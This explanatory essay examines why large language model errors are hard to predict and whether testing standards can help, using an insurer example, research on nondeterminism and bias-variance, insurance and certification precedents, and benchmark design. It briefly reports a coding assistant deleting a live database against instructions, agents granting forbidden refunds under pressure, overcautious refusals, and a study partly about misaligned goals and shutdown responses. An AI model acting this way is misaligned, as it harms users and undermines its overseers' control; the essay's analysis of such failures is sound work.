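# Testing standards as a remedy for unpredictable errors in large language models

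## What makes language model errors hard to predict

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and companies use them to answer customers, write software and summarise documents. Users find the models' mistakes hard to foresee. The same model may solve a difficult problem, fail an easy one, and give a different answer when someone asks again. One proposed remedy is a testing standard, an agreed rule for what must be tested, how, and what result counts as a pass. How much such a standard can help depends on the kind of error.

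### How a model produces an answer

The prompt is the text a user sends. The model breaks it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

Suppose an insurer's assistant answers customers' questions about their policies, and after the words "You must report a theft within", the model gives "30" a probability of 0.7 and "14" a probability of 0.2. About seven in ten runs, or attempts at the question, will then continue with 30 and two in ten with 14. The rest of the answer builds on that number. The temperature setting controls how strongly the software favours more likely tokens. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely one.

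Researchers usually measure a model with a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a rule for grading the answers. Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly, so "I don't know" counts the same as a wrong answer. An accuracy of 90% doesn't show whether the model declined to answer the other 10% or produced hallucinations, which are plausible, confidently stated falsehoods.

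### Variation with random sampling switched off

A language model often gives different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature 0, which removes the random choice of tokens, because of rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 gives 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1008, which rounds to 1010. A model does an enormous number of such additions for every token, and when two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can decide between them.

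*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the variation between runs to batching. A server handles requests from many users together, and the order in which the software adds numbers changes with the size of the batch. One customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Many engineers blamed the parallel processors in graphics chips, which may finish their shares of the work in a different order each time. Horace He rejects this explanation because the same matrix multiplication, run a thousand times on the same chip, gave identical results.

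Horace He ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 on Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, and got 80 different texts. The most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the test used software that keeps the order of additions fixed at any batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. This software was slower. In a separate trial on a smaller model, it took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26.

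Neither version of Feynman's birthplace is wrong, so the experiment shows differences in text and is only indirect evidence about mistakes. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured accuracy across 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, with random sampling switched off. Accuracy varied between them, though storing numbers with more digits reduced the variation considerably. The problem was most pronounced in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, because a small rounding difference in an early token could change all the steps that followed.

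If the model's arithmetic is deterministic, a test can be repeated exactly, which helps whoever investigates a failure. But the answer can still be wrong, and a customer who words the question differently may get a different answer.

### Four kinds of unpredictability

Variation between runs affects test scores as well as single answers. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports 60,000 attempts at a benchmark of real programming problems by coding agents, which are models that carry out tasks through software tools. Scores differed between runs with identical settings, even at temperature 0, so a gain of three percentage points on a single run could be due to chance alone.

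Answers also vary with the wording of a request. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) describes a model that fails at "Add 3913 and 92" but succeeds at "3913 + 92 =". *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) gives an example closer to the insurer's business, in which an assistant may handle "cancel my subscription" but fail on "end my plan".

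Errors are hard to predict across tasks because a model that succeeds at a hard task may still fail at an easy one. Models have reached gold-medal standard at the world finals of a university programming contest, yet Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found in *Humanity's First Exam* that several models could not reliably count how many coffee mugs in a picture had no steam. People normally assume that someone who can do calculus can also count. A user who makes the same assumption about a model will trust it on tasks where it is unreliable.

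The last kind concerns confidence. If the insurer's assistant gives a wrong deadline in the same assured tone as a right one, the user can't tell them apart by tone. Researchers use the term "calibration" for how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Answers given with 80% confidence, for example, should be correct 80% of the time. Poor calibration makes the other three kinds worse, because the user gets no warning of when to check.

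These properties don't necessarily improve with accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released over about two years, on two benchmarks. They scored each model for consistency between runs, robustness to rewording and technical faults, and how well its confidence predicted success. Accuracy rose noticeably over the period, but reliability rose only a little. They also point out that two systems can have the same accuracy even if one fails predictably on particular tasks and the other fails at random.

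### Systematic and random error

Suppose the insurer compares two assistants by asking each one the same five questions ten times. Assistant A gets four questions right every time and the one about the theft deadline wrong every time. Assistant B gets each question right eight times out of ten. Both give 40 correct answers out of 50, so both have an accuracy of 80%.

Statisticians call the systematic part of an error bias and the random part variance. Score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and let *p* be the share of runs in which the model gets a question right. The error is the average squared distance from a perfect score of 1, and it splits exactly in two:

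$$\underbrace{1-p}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{(1-p)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}$$

Assistant A has an error of 0 on four questions and 1 on the theft deadline (*p* = 0), so its average error over the five questions is 0.2, all of it bias. Assistant B has *p* = 0.8 on every question, so its average error is also 0.2, but 0.04 of that is bias and 0.16 is variance.

A tester who puts each question to assistant A once will find the bad deadline, and the insurer can then correct it or route such questions to a person. The same test gives assistant B a perfect score about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If an error appears, a tester who repeats the question will probably get the right answer and may conclude that nothing is wrong. Customers who ask B twice have a fair chance of noticing a problem, but those who ask A twice get the same wrong deadline both times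 and have more reason to believe it.

How a model's error splits into bias and variance depends on how the tester scores its answers. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model might never pick the right one and pick the three wrong ones equally often. If the tester records only right or wrong, all of this error is bias. A finer measure, the Brier score, adds up the squared gaps between the model's answer and the correct answer across all four options. It gives each wrong pick an error of 2, of which 1.33 is bias and 0.67 is variance, so a third of the error counts as random even though the model is always wrong.

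### How much of the error is random

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured this split in real models in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. For AI safety reasons, they wanted to know whether a very capable system that does harm will be consistently pursuing a goal that nobody intended (bias) or failing in a way that looks more like an industrial accident (variance). They defined "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. In the insurer's example, assistant A scores 0 and assistant B scores 0.8.

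The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The researchers ran each question at least 30 times. The tests included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench (repairing faults in real software) and a set of questions about safety, such as how a model responds to the prospect of being disconnected. On GPQA and MMLU, the researchers also varied the worked examples before each question, using ten sets of examples with three runs each, so the variance they measured on those two tests reflects differences between both runs and prompts.

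The clearest result is that, in every setting, the random share of the error was higher on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning usually goes with harder questions, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question, split at the median length. The longer runs had a clearly higher random share and nearly the same accuracy.

Model size had mixed effects. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors of both kinds. As the models grew, the random share of errors fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, a trend the researchers call noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias shrank much faster than variance, which means they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned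 to reach it reliably.

Setting a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered the random share of error in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers had a larger effect. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, so averaging four left about a quarter of it, while bias did not change. Averaging is harder to use with an agent that takes irreversible actions, such as deleting a database.

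The paper drew sharp criticism on the forum LessWrong. *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* objects that the measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything scores as perfectly coherent, while a nearly faultless one scores as highly incoherent if its few remaining errors are random. The researchers conceded in reply that parts of their blog post had overstated the implications, and revised it to stress that they were measuring the make-up of errors, not their number. They stood by the link between incoherence and task length, which they called "extremely robust". *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions that link. It suggests that a long chain of plausible reasoning may justify more of the answer options than a short one can, in which case the pattern would come from the questions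 and be weak evidence about the models.

That last objection is a good one against any claim that longer reasoning causes randomness. It matters less to someone testing a model, because the correlation is enough to show that a single run is least informative on long tasks. The proportions of consistent and varying errors will differ from one test to another. On the much easier questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues attributed roughly half of the shortfall in reliability to questions that a model failed every time and half to answers that changed between runs.

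### Human difficulty and model error

A language model's errors would be much less of a problem if people could tell in advance which questions it would get wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested whether people could do this with 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. Their findings come from that generation of models, but their framing of the problem has lasted.

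The researchers used five benchmarks: additions of up to 100 digits, anagrams, questions about the location and size of cities, science questions, and practical text-editing jobs such as shortening an agenda. They worded the questions in each benchmark in 15 natural ways. In one study, they measured how hard people expected the questions to be. In another, people judged whether model answers were right. The researchers classified the model answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant, where an avoidant answer declines or otherwise fails to address the question.

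Human expectations predicted the trend fairly well. Within each kind of task, the models did worse as the questions got harder for people. But errors rarely disappeared, even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, and no LLaMA model reached 60% correct even at the easiest level. The main exception was GPT-4, which was almost perfect on the easier science questions.

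The newer models in the study also declined to answer less often. In the later GPT models, wrong answers replaced much of the avoidance seen in the early ones, and in GPT-4 avoidance almost disappeared. The models did not decline noticeably more as questions got harder, when declining would have been most useful. Zhou and colleagues suspected that training was partly responsible, since it had usually penalised answers that hedged. The people checking the answers did not make up for this, because they often accepted wrong answers as correct. Both the model and the checker made few mistakes only on easy additions and a range of anagrams, where checking is simple. The newer models were less sensitive to wording, though the improvement was uneven.

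The study left out models that reason at length or use tools, and most of its participants were not experts. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of the same problems in models from late 2024, including OpenAI's o1-preview, but these anecdotes can't show how common the failures were.

Models have since improved a great deal on easy questions. In late 2026, the five best systems that Kelly and colleagues tested got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try, though the questions were chosen because some earlier model had failed them. The relation between human difficulty and model errors also looks different. Across types of task, people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, and well on counting objects, where the models were weak. This does not quite contradict the older result, because Zhou and colleagues compared harder and easier questions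 within one type of task, while Kelly and colleagues compared one type with another. A customer may still be right to trust the insurer's assistant more on a short policy than on a long one, but the customer's sense of which kinds of job are easy is a much worse guide to when to trust it.

### Institutions built for human mistakes

Organisations already know a lot about catching errors. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2025) argue that much of this knowledge rests on regularities in how people make mistakes. They say that people tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge and in clusters, so one calculus error probably means there are others. People also make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted, and they often say they don't know when a question is beyond them.

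Safeguards against human error rely on its regularities. Casinos rotate their dealers because attention fades, and hospital staff mark the limb before an operation because operating on the wrong one is a known mistake. Similarly, an insurer may give new clerks the simple claims, or recheck a clerk's other flood claims after finding a mistake in one. Schneier and Sanders say that language model errors have none of the regularities that make these methods work. They say the errors occur at seemingly random times, do not cluster around topics, and are stated with full confidence. If that is right, a model's mistake about flood damage gives the insurer no reason to check its flood claims before its theft claims.

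Schneier and Sanders probably overstate how little errors cluster, at least for current models. Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of wrong answers on their test to visual perception, and an insurer could plan around that cluster by having people read the photographs of damage. Schneier and Sanders also acknowledge that some of the strangeness is familiar, since pollsters have long known that the wording of a question can change people's answers drastically. Their point about confidence seems to me stronger than their point about clustering, and it fits what Zhou and colleagues saw when people checked model answers.

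 The reason is practical: a clerk who hesitates prompts a second look, and an assistant that never hesitates does not.

Schneier and Sanders propose two approaches. Developers could train models to make more human-like mistakes, for instance by penalising unintelligible errors more heavily, so that existing safeguards would catch more of them. Or organisations could build new safeguards that human staff would find intolerable, such as asking a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the answers. Until then, Schneier and Sanders would confine models to decisions that suit their actual abilities, much as employers keep people who make bizarre and inconsistent mistakes away from important decisions. Repeated questioning would help the insurer with assistant B, whose errors are mostly random. It would not help with assistant A, which would give the same wrong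 deadline every time, and the insurer could find that error only by checking the answer against the policy.

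## Why stronger testing is proposed as the remedy

Finding assistant A's wrong deadline in a test would not stop the assistant from giving it, because testing measures errors but doesn't change the model. Testing reduces harm only if someone acts on the result, whether the insurer, its clerks, a company choosing between products or the model's developer.

### Four routes from a test to less harm

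An organisation can limit or block a particular use of a model. If the assistant fails on questions about deadlines, the insurer can send those questions to a clerk or keep the assistant away from customers altogether. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan advise companies to consider setting a minimum reliability that a system must reach before it leaves the trial stage, much as an aircraft must be certified before it enters service. A minimum does little if the insurer chooses it after seeing the score or won't delay a launch to meet it.

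Test results can also show where people need to check the output. In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), sent to a US government centre for AI standards, the same research group distinguishes augmentation, where a person approves the output before it takes effect, from automation, where nobody does. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without that approval. Testing saves the most checking when failures are concentrated in one place, as assistant A's are, whereas a clerk would have to read every answer from assistant B.

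Buyers can compare products that have all taken the same test. An insurer could then choose the assistant that makes fewer mistakes about deadlines, even if another writes more pleasantly.

Finally, a test gives developers a target to train for. The Princeton researchers report that recent models have become better calibrated and break fewer explicit rules, but have not become more consistent. They infer that developers have been training for the qualities that improved. But a benchmark that gives no credit for "I don't know" rewards guessing. Developers may also fix individual examples without fixing the underlying fault. Soon after ChatGPT's release in 2022, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis wrote in Communications of the ACM that OpenAI quickly added a canned refusal after users publicised sexist and racist answers. People got around the refusal by phrasing requests indirectly, while ChatGPT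 gave absurdly cautious replies to some harmless requests.

### Estimating a rate without foreseeing each error

Nobody can foresee which house will burn down, but insurers can estimate how many will, and that is enough to sell fire cover. Munich Re, a large reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), makes a similar case for AI. It insured its first AI risk in 2018 and its first language model in 2019. The argument in Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* comes down to this:

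1. Even the most accurate model will sometimes be wrong, and nobody can foresee each error.
2. On a well-defined task, tests can estimate how often the model will fall short and how much that will cost.
3. Someone who knows the rate and the cost can price the risk or refuse it.
4. Testing can therefore make errors manageable without making them individually predictable.

If the assistant answers 10,000 questions a month and its error rate in tests is 1%, the insurer should expect about 100 wrong answers a month. If the errors are independent, the monthly total will usually fall between 80 and 120. At an average of $40 each, the errors would cost about $4,000 a month, which the insurer can weigh against the wages of the clerks it would otherwise need.

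Munich Re sells this kind of cover, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its conditions are strict. The evaluation must test a single specified task. The developer must define which questions the system accepts and what counts as a hallucination, and the test must cover the whole range of inputs or a representative sample of them. Munich Re considers it nearly impossible to set a constant performance threshold for a model that people use indiscriminately for many purposes. It also requires continuous monitoring, because the underlying model's supplier may change it. If performance drops, Munich Re may pause the cover, move the threshold or change the price. According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company estimates future underperformance from past performance data, which works only as long as the future resembles the past.

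Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, assessed AI failures against six conditions for insurability: losses should be random, measurable, independent of one another, limited in size and unintentional, and the premium should be affordable. They judged that hallucination meets all six, but that the failure of a foundation model, the general model on which many companies build their products, does not meet the conditions on independence, size and affordability.

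The insurer's example shows why independence matters. If 5% of customers ask about theft deadlines and an update makes the assistant answer all of them incorrectly, it will make about 500 extra errors that month, far outside the expected range. Other insurers using the same model may see a similar rise in errors at the same time, so pooling their losses gives little protection.

Insurers differ on whether to cover errors made by AI. Leung and colleagues counted eight products whose public materials claim to cover hallucination, but other insurers have added exclusions for AI, some of them very broad. This evidence comes from what insurers advertise or file, and whether a claim is paid could still depend on the contract's wording. The argument for insurance is strongest for a narrow task with many small, separate errors, and weakest when one fault affects everybody at once or a single error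 would be ruinous.

### Certification in aviation, nuclear power and cars

An average error rate gives a clumsy greeting and a wrong deadline the same weight. Rabanser and colleagues argue that safety-critical industries have long certified consistent behaviour and limits on the severity of failure, as well as average performance. They conclude that developers and users should hold AI agents to similar requirements, because agents now take actions whose failures also have serious consequences.

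Other industries provide specific precedents. US aviation rules require flight-critical software to behave deterministically, so that the same conditions always produce the same result, and aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The US nuclear regulator sets response times for the computers that protect reactors, and its risk models cover thousands of possible failures. A standard for cars, ISO/PAS 21448, deals with cases in which every component works as designed but the system still does something unsafe. The Princeton researchers consider such cases directly analogous to the failures of AI agents. The description also fits a language model well, because the assistant can give a wrong deadline even when no part of the software has broken.

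The case for measuring the severity of errors is strong. An assistant that words 2% of its answers slightly awkwardly is safer than one that gives a wrong deadline in 1% of them, even though it makes errors twice as often. Consistency is not always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a creative writing assistant should not produce the same story every time, and assistant A gives the same wrong deadline every time.

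Aviation's target also depends on much more than testing. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can establish such a rate with test flights before an aircraft enters service. Engineers meet the target partly by analysing how each component can fail and adding backups. Nobody can yet list the parts of a language model and say how each one fails. Backups also help less, because a second copy of a model has the same systematic errors.

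The Princeton University response estimates that agents working autonomously in critical settings will need to succeed between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time, and it judged in March 2026 that no agent came close. For an assistant that answers 10,000 questions a month, the lower rate would mean ten errors a month and the higher rate about one every ten months. The comparison with engineering is therefore a good reason to test consistency and severity, but passing such tests would give far less assurance than certifying an aircraft does.

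### What buyers cannot see

A company that tries an assistant for an afternoon sees a few dozen answers, nearly all of them in the same confident tone. The seller has usually seen many more and has reason to present them favourably. If buyers can't tell a reliable product from an unreliable one, they can't reward the better one, so somebody needs to publish comparable test results. Rabanser and colleagues support part of this argument when they write that the AI industry has no good tools for measuring reliability. In law, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford supplies another part. Research tools for lawyers have turned out to be "more fallible than they purport to be", writes Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*

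The usual evidence is the number of court filings with invented citations. The legal scholar Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that it held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year. The database listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports a total of 2,334 by 23 November.

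The total can only grow, so the quarterly figures are more informative. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and he doubts that invented citations are a major problem: "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." The database can't show whether he is right, because it doesn't count filings that used AI without trouble and it misses fabrications that no court noticed. It provides a minimum number of incidents and can't be used to calculate any product's error rate.

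It is also weaker evidence about buyers than it first appears. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, though more than 800 involve lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned them, they submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. A published error rate might have made the lawyers more careful, but they could have found the errors by looking up the cases.

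Paid research tools give the argument better support. Many use retrieval, in which the software fetches real documents and the model answers from them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found in 2025 that such tools still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. A law firm could not have learned those rates from a sales demonstration, and the difference between them is large enough to affect which tool it chooses. The products may have improved since, which is a reason to repeat the test.

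### The precedent of face recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested face recognition software for many years, and its results show what a public test can achieve. In one test, the software receives a photograph and must find another picture of the same person in a large database. NIST doesn't release the photographs, so developers can't train on them, and it publishes each developer's results by name.

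*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) reports an exact repeat of a test from October 2013, whose results NIST had published in 2014. The database held pictures of 1.6 million people. The best software failed to put the right person first in 4.1% of searches in 2013 and 0.23% in 2018, a fall of about 94%. By 2018, at least 28 developers had software that beat the best of 2013.

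NIST attributes the gains to developers replacing their old algorithms, wholly or partly, with deep convolutional neural networks, which learn what features to use from large numbers of images. NIST had also run tests between 2010 and 2013, when progress was modest. NEC, the leading developer, reduced its misses by about 30% in that period, and the other active developers reduced theirs by about 10%. Had the best software kept improving at NEC's earlier pace, its miss rate in mid-2018 would have been about 2.4%, ten times the actual figure. NIST tested in both periods, so testing can't explain why progress was faster in the later one.

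Testing may still have helped the new method to spread. Grother and colleagues say that NIST's evaluations "have fostered improvements in the state of the art", and developers received technical feedback after each phase in 2018. But this is NIST's assessment of its own programme, and there is no similar industry without tests to compare it with. Much of the academic research on the new networks also addressed other problems, such as recognising faces in news and social media photographs. The precedent is therefore weak evidence that testing makes developers improve faster, and these figures do not show how much of the fall testing caused.

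It is much better evidence for the other three routes. Error rates on the same task ranged from a few tenths of a percent to more than 50%, and the report concluded that some developers' algorithms "should not be deployed". It advised users to check whether their installed software was older than the versions tested. Route Fifty's *Facial recognition shows big improvements* (2018) carried similar advice to upgrade or consider inviting new bids. The results also showed that human review was needed for at least 10% of images, mostly those of poor quality or of people who had aged a lot. For these, the software often found the right person but with too little confidence to tell a true match from a false one.

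Buyers still had to look at the results that matched their use, or they could choose the wrong product. In a database of 12 million people, Microsoft's software missed the right person in 0.45% of searches when it could simply name its best guess. A border agency, for example, would also want few false alarms. When NIST limited these to one in a thousand searches for people not in the database, Microsoft's miss rate rose to 15.8%, while another developer's algorithm had a rate of 10.7%.

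Face recognition results are easier to grade than a language model's answers. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, so NIST could repeat its test five years later with the same answer key. A customer's question to the insurer's assistant may have many acceptable answers, and graders may disagree about some of them.

### Errors nobody can list

A tester can't write a question for a mistake that nobody has thought of. Marcus and Davis, for example, had spent three years looking for weaknesses in language models, including in simple arithmetic, before it occurred to them to ask whether the models could count. The first version of ChatGPT could not reliably count to four. Marcus and Davis responded by setting up a public collection of errors, reasoning that many people would think of tests that no single scientist would.

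Random sampling is another way to find errors that nobody predicted. An insurer can draw questions from its customers' real conversations and have a clerk grade the model's replies. An unforeseen kind of mistake will appear in the sample about as often as it occurs in use. But a sample of 500 questions will probably miss an error that arises once in 10,000, however much damage it does, and no sample of past questions covers a new type of policy. Munich Re acknowledges that representative data may be hard to obtain in medicine, insurance and law, where records are sensitive. In those fields it suggests continuous testing with human feedback, which will find some errors only after customers have encountered them.

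### False confidence after a pass

A good test result can make people careless. Suppose an insurer's AI assistant gets 5% of answers wrong and a clerk who reads every answer catches four-fifths of the mistakes, so 1% of customers receive a wrong answer. The developer improves the assistant, a test correctly measures its error rate as 2%, and the insurer dismisses the clerk. Now 2% of customers receive a wrong answer, twice the earlier share, even though the assistant improved and the test was accurate.

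Real systems have also performed much worse in use than their makers expected. New York City's official chatbot gave ten journalists different and incorrect answers to the same question, and Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Rabanser and colleagues say that the organisations involved had judged these systems capable in internal assessments. These cases show that the assessments were inadequate, but not that testing made anyone less careful.

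Supporters of testing reply that a pass should specify the task, the model version and the safeguards used in the test, and should lapse when any of these changes. Munich Re's right to pause its cover works similarly. This answers the objection if somebody enforces the limits. The objection still holds when a general mark of approval hides those limits, or when an organisation removes a check because of the pass without first measuring how many errors that check was catching.

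### Testing compared with other safeguards

The money might do more good if it paid for software that checks answers as the model produces them, a trusted database from which the model takes facts, or a person to review the output. Hicks, who writes for the non-profit Free Law Project, shows how software can check legal citations. The organisation's free lookup tool compares a citation with more than 18 million in its records and flags it if there is no match. This is a cheaper and more certain way to catch invented cases than any benchmark. Similarly, the insurer could have the software copy theft deadlines from the customer's policy.

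The lookup will not show whether a real case supports the lawyer's point, so someone has to read the case carefully. Hicks also cites research in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that their client didn't need to give up, and only a lawyer who knows the client would be likely to notice. Human reviewers also make mistakes. The people in Zhou and colleagues' study often accepted wrong answers, and Grother and colleagues describe human review of face matches as error-prone. So the safeguards need testing too. Free Law Project is building a tool that flags overturned cases and is testing it on a benchmark that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped make.

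Whether testing saves money depends mainly on the volume of answers. Suppose an insurer runs a thorough test twice a year at $60,000 each time, and a clerk's review costs $1 per answer. At 10,000 answers a month, reviewing everything costs $120,000 a year, the same as the tests, but only the review stops errors. At 100,000 answers a month, full review costs $1.2 million a year. If the test shows that nearly all the serious mistakes fall in a tenth of the questions, clerks can review only those, and testing and review together cost $240,000 a year.

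The objection therefore holds when there are few enough answers for people to read them all, or when an easy lookup can show whether an answer is correct, but not when there are too many answers to review and nobody yet knows which ones need it.

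## Defining an error and building the test

Someone has to decide what counts as a wrong answer before a test can show which answers need a clerk's attention. In an invented example, a health insurer runs an assistant that answers 20,000 questions a month from its members. The insurer calls an answer a serious error if it wrongly tells a member that the plan does or doesn't cover a treatment. It will tolerate one serious error in every 1,000 answers, or 20 a month. To find out whether the assistant meets that limit, the insurer needs realistic questions, correct reference answers and a reliable way to grade the assistant's answers.

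### Stating the task and its users

The insurer starts by writing down what the assistant is for and who uses it. A useful statement of purpose is that the assistant explains what a member's own plan covers, what the member will pay and how to file a claim, and that it passes medical questions to a nurse. "Answering members' questions" is too broad, because it includes everything from office hours to whether a lump needs a scan. The insurer should also describe the members, most of whom don't know insurance vocabulary and some of whom have just had a claim refused and will argue.

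Including customers who argue in a test can change which model looks best. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines τ-bench (tau-bench), a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline or shop customers and must follow a written company policy. The customer presses for an exception in only some of the tasks. The researchers took 13 such airline tasks and counted how often the pressure led to a refund, credit or upgrade that the policy forbade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same benchmark score, but GPT-4 Turbo broke the policy under pressure roughly four times as often. The difference is large, although 13 tasks is a small sample. The health insurer's test should therefore include members who write things like "my doctor says you have to pay for this".

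### Whether the test measures what it claims to

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about the thing the test is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers want to measure things they can't observe directly, such as personality. A multiple-choice quiz on insurance terms would have low construct validity as a test of the insurer's assistant, because a model could define "deductible" perfectly and still misread a member's plan.

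Many published benchmarks come without evidence that they measure what they claim to. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave such evidence, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate, since most papers had one main reviewer. On the 46 papers reviewed twice, agreement was moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

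A test may also measure skills besides the intended one. Bean and colleagues discuss GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. To solve one, a model has to understand the text, reason about it and do the arithmetic, so a wrong answer doesn't show which step failed. They recommend testing the other skills separately. The insurer's assistant may give a wrong answer about coverage because the software fetched the wrong plan document or because the model misread the right one. The tester can tell these faults apart by repeating the question with the correct document supplied.

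Researchers can also check benchmarks against each other. Two tests of the same thing should rank models in a similar order, and tests of different things should agree less. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. One benchmark, BBQ, is supposed to measure social bias, but its accuracy score ranked models more like tests of reasoning than like other tests of bias. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model, so a company may be presenting better reasoning as less bias.

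Benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. Desai and colleagues point out that one of the tests may be bad, or both may be reasonable tests of different things that share a name. The second possibility is a good reason for the insurer to write "tells a member that the plan covers a treatment when it doesn't" in its standard rather than "is unsafe".

### Sampling questions from real use

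The most direct way to get realistic questions is to draw them at random from the insurer's own records, remove the personal details and leave the spelling mistakes in. Bean and colleagues found random sampling in only 17.1% of benchmarks, while 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to obtain. They give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. It uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will do with larger numbers. The questions on an insurer's help page have a similar problem, because staff tend to choose ones with clear answers.

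Since a random sample contains few rare questions, the insurer can deliberately add more of the important ones, as long as it corrects for this when it calculates the overall error rate. Suppose questions about gene therapy make up 1% of what members ask but 200 of the 1,000 test questions. The assistant gets 10% of these wrong and 0.5% of the others. It has then made 24 errors on the test, or 2.4%. In real use, the rate would be

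$$0.01 \times 10\% + 0.99 \times 0.5\% \approx 0.6\%,$$

about a quarter of the uncorrected figure.

### Defining correct and wrong answers

Suppose a member asks an insurer's assistant whether the plan covers a knee scan, and the plan pays only if the doctor gets approval first. An assistant that answers "yes" is right that the scan is covered, but the member may skip the approval and have to pay the whole bill. The insurer could reasonably count this as a serious error, since a false "yes" could leave the member with the same bill. The insurer also has to decide how to grade "this is usually covered, but check your plan", and it needs a separate rule for "I don't know". If it makes these decisions after the test, graders will judge the same answer differently, and anyone who wants the assistant to pass will be tempted to grade leniently.

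A definition can be too loose or too strict. Kirgis and colleagues cite an analysis by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of code that had passed SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. The software's maintainers would have rejected nearly half of that code, often for reasons the benchmark didn't check, such as poor readability. The grading rule on another benchmark, CORE-Bench, accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers, which understated the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%.

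### Grading errors by severity

Severity grading lets a wrong answer about surgery count for more than a wrong telephone number. Rabanser and colleagues give each violation of a rule a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0 for low, medium or high severity. They then calculate risk by multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average weight of those violations:

$$\text{risk} = P(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity}$$

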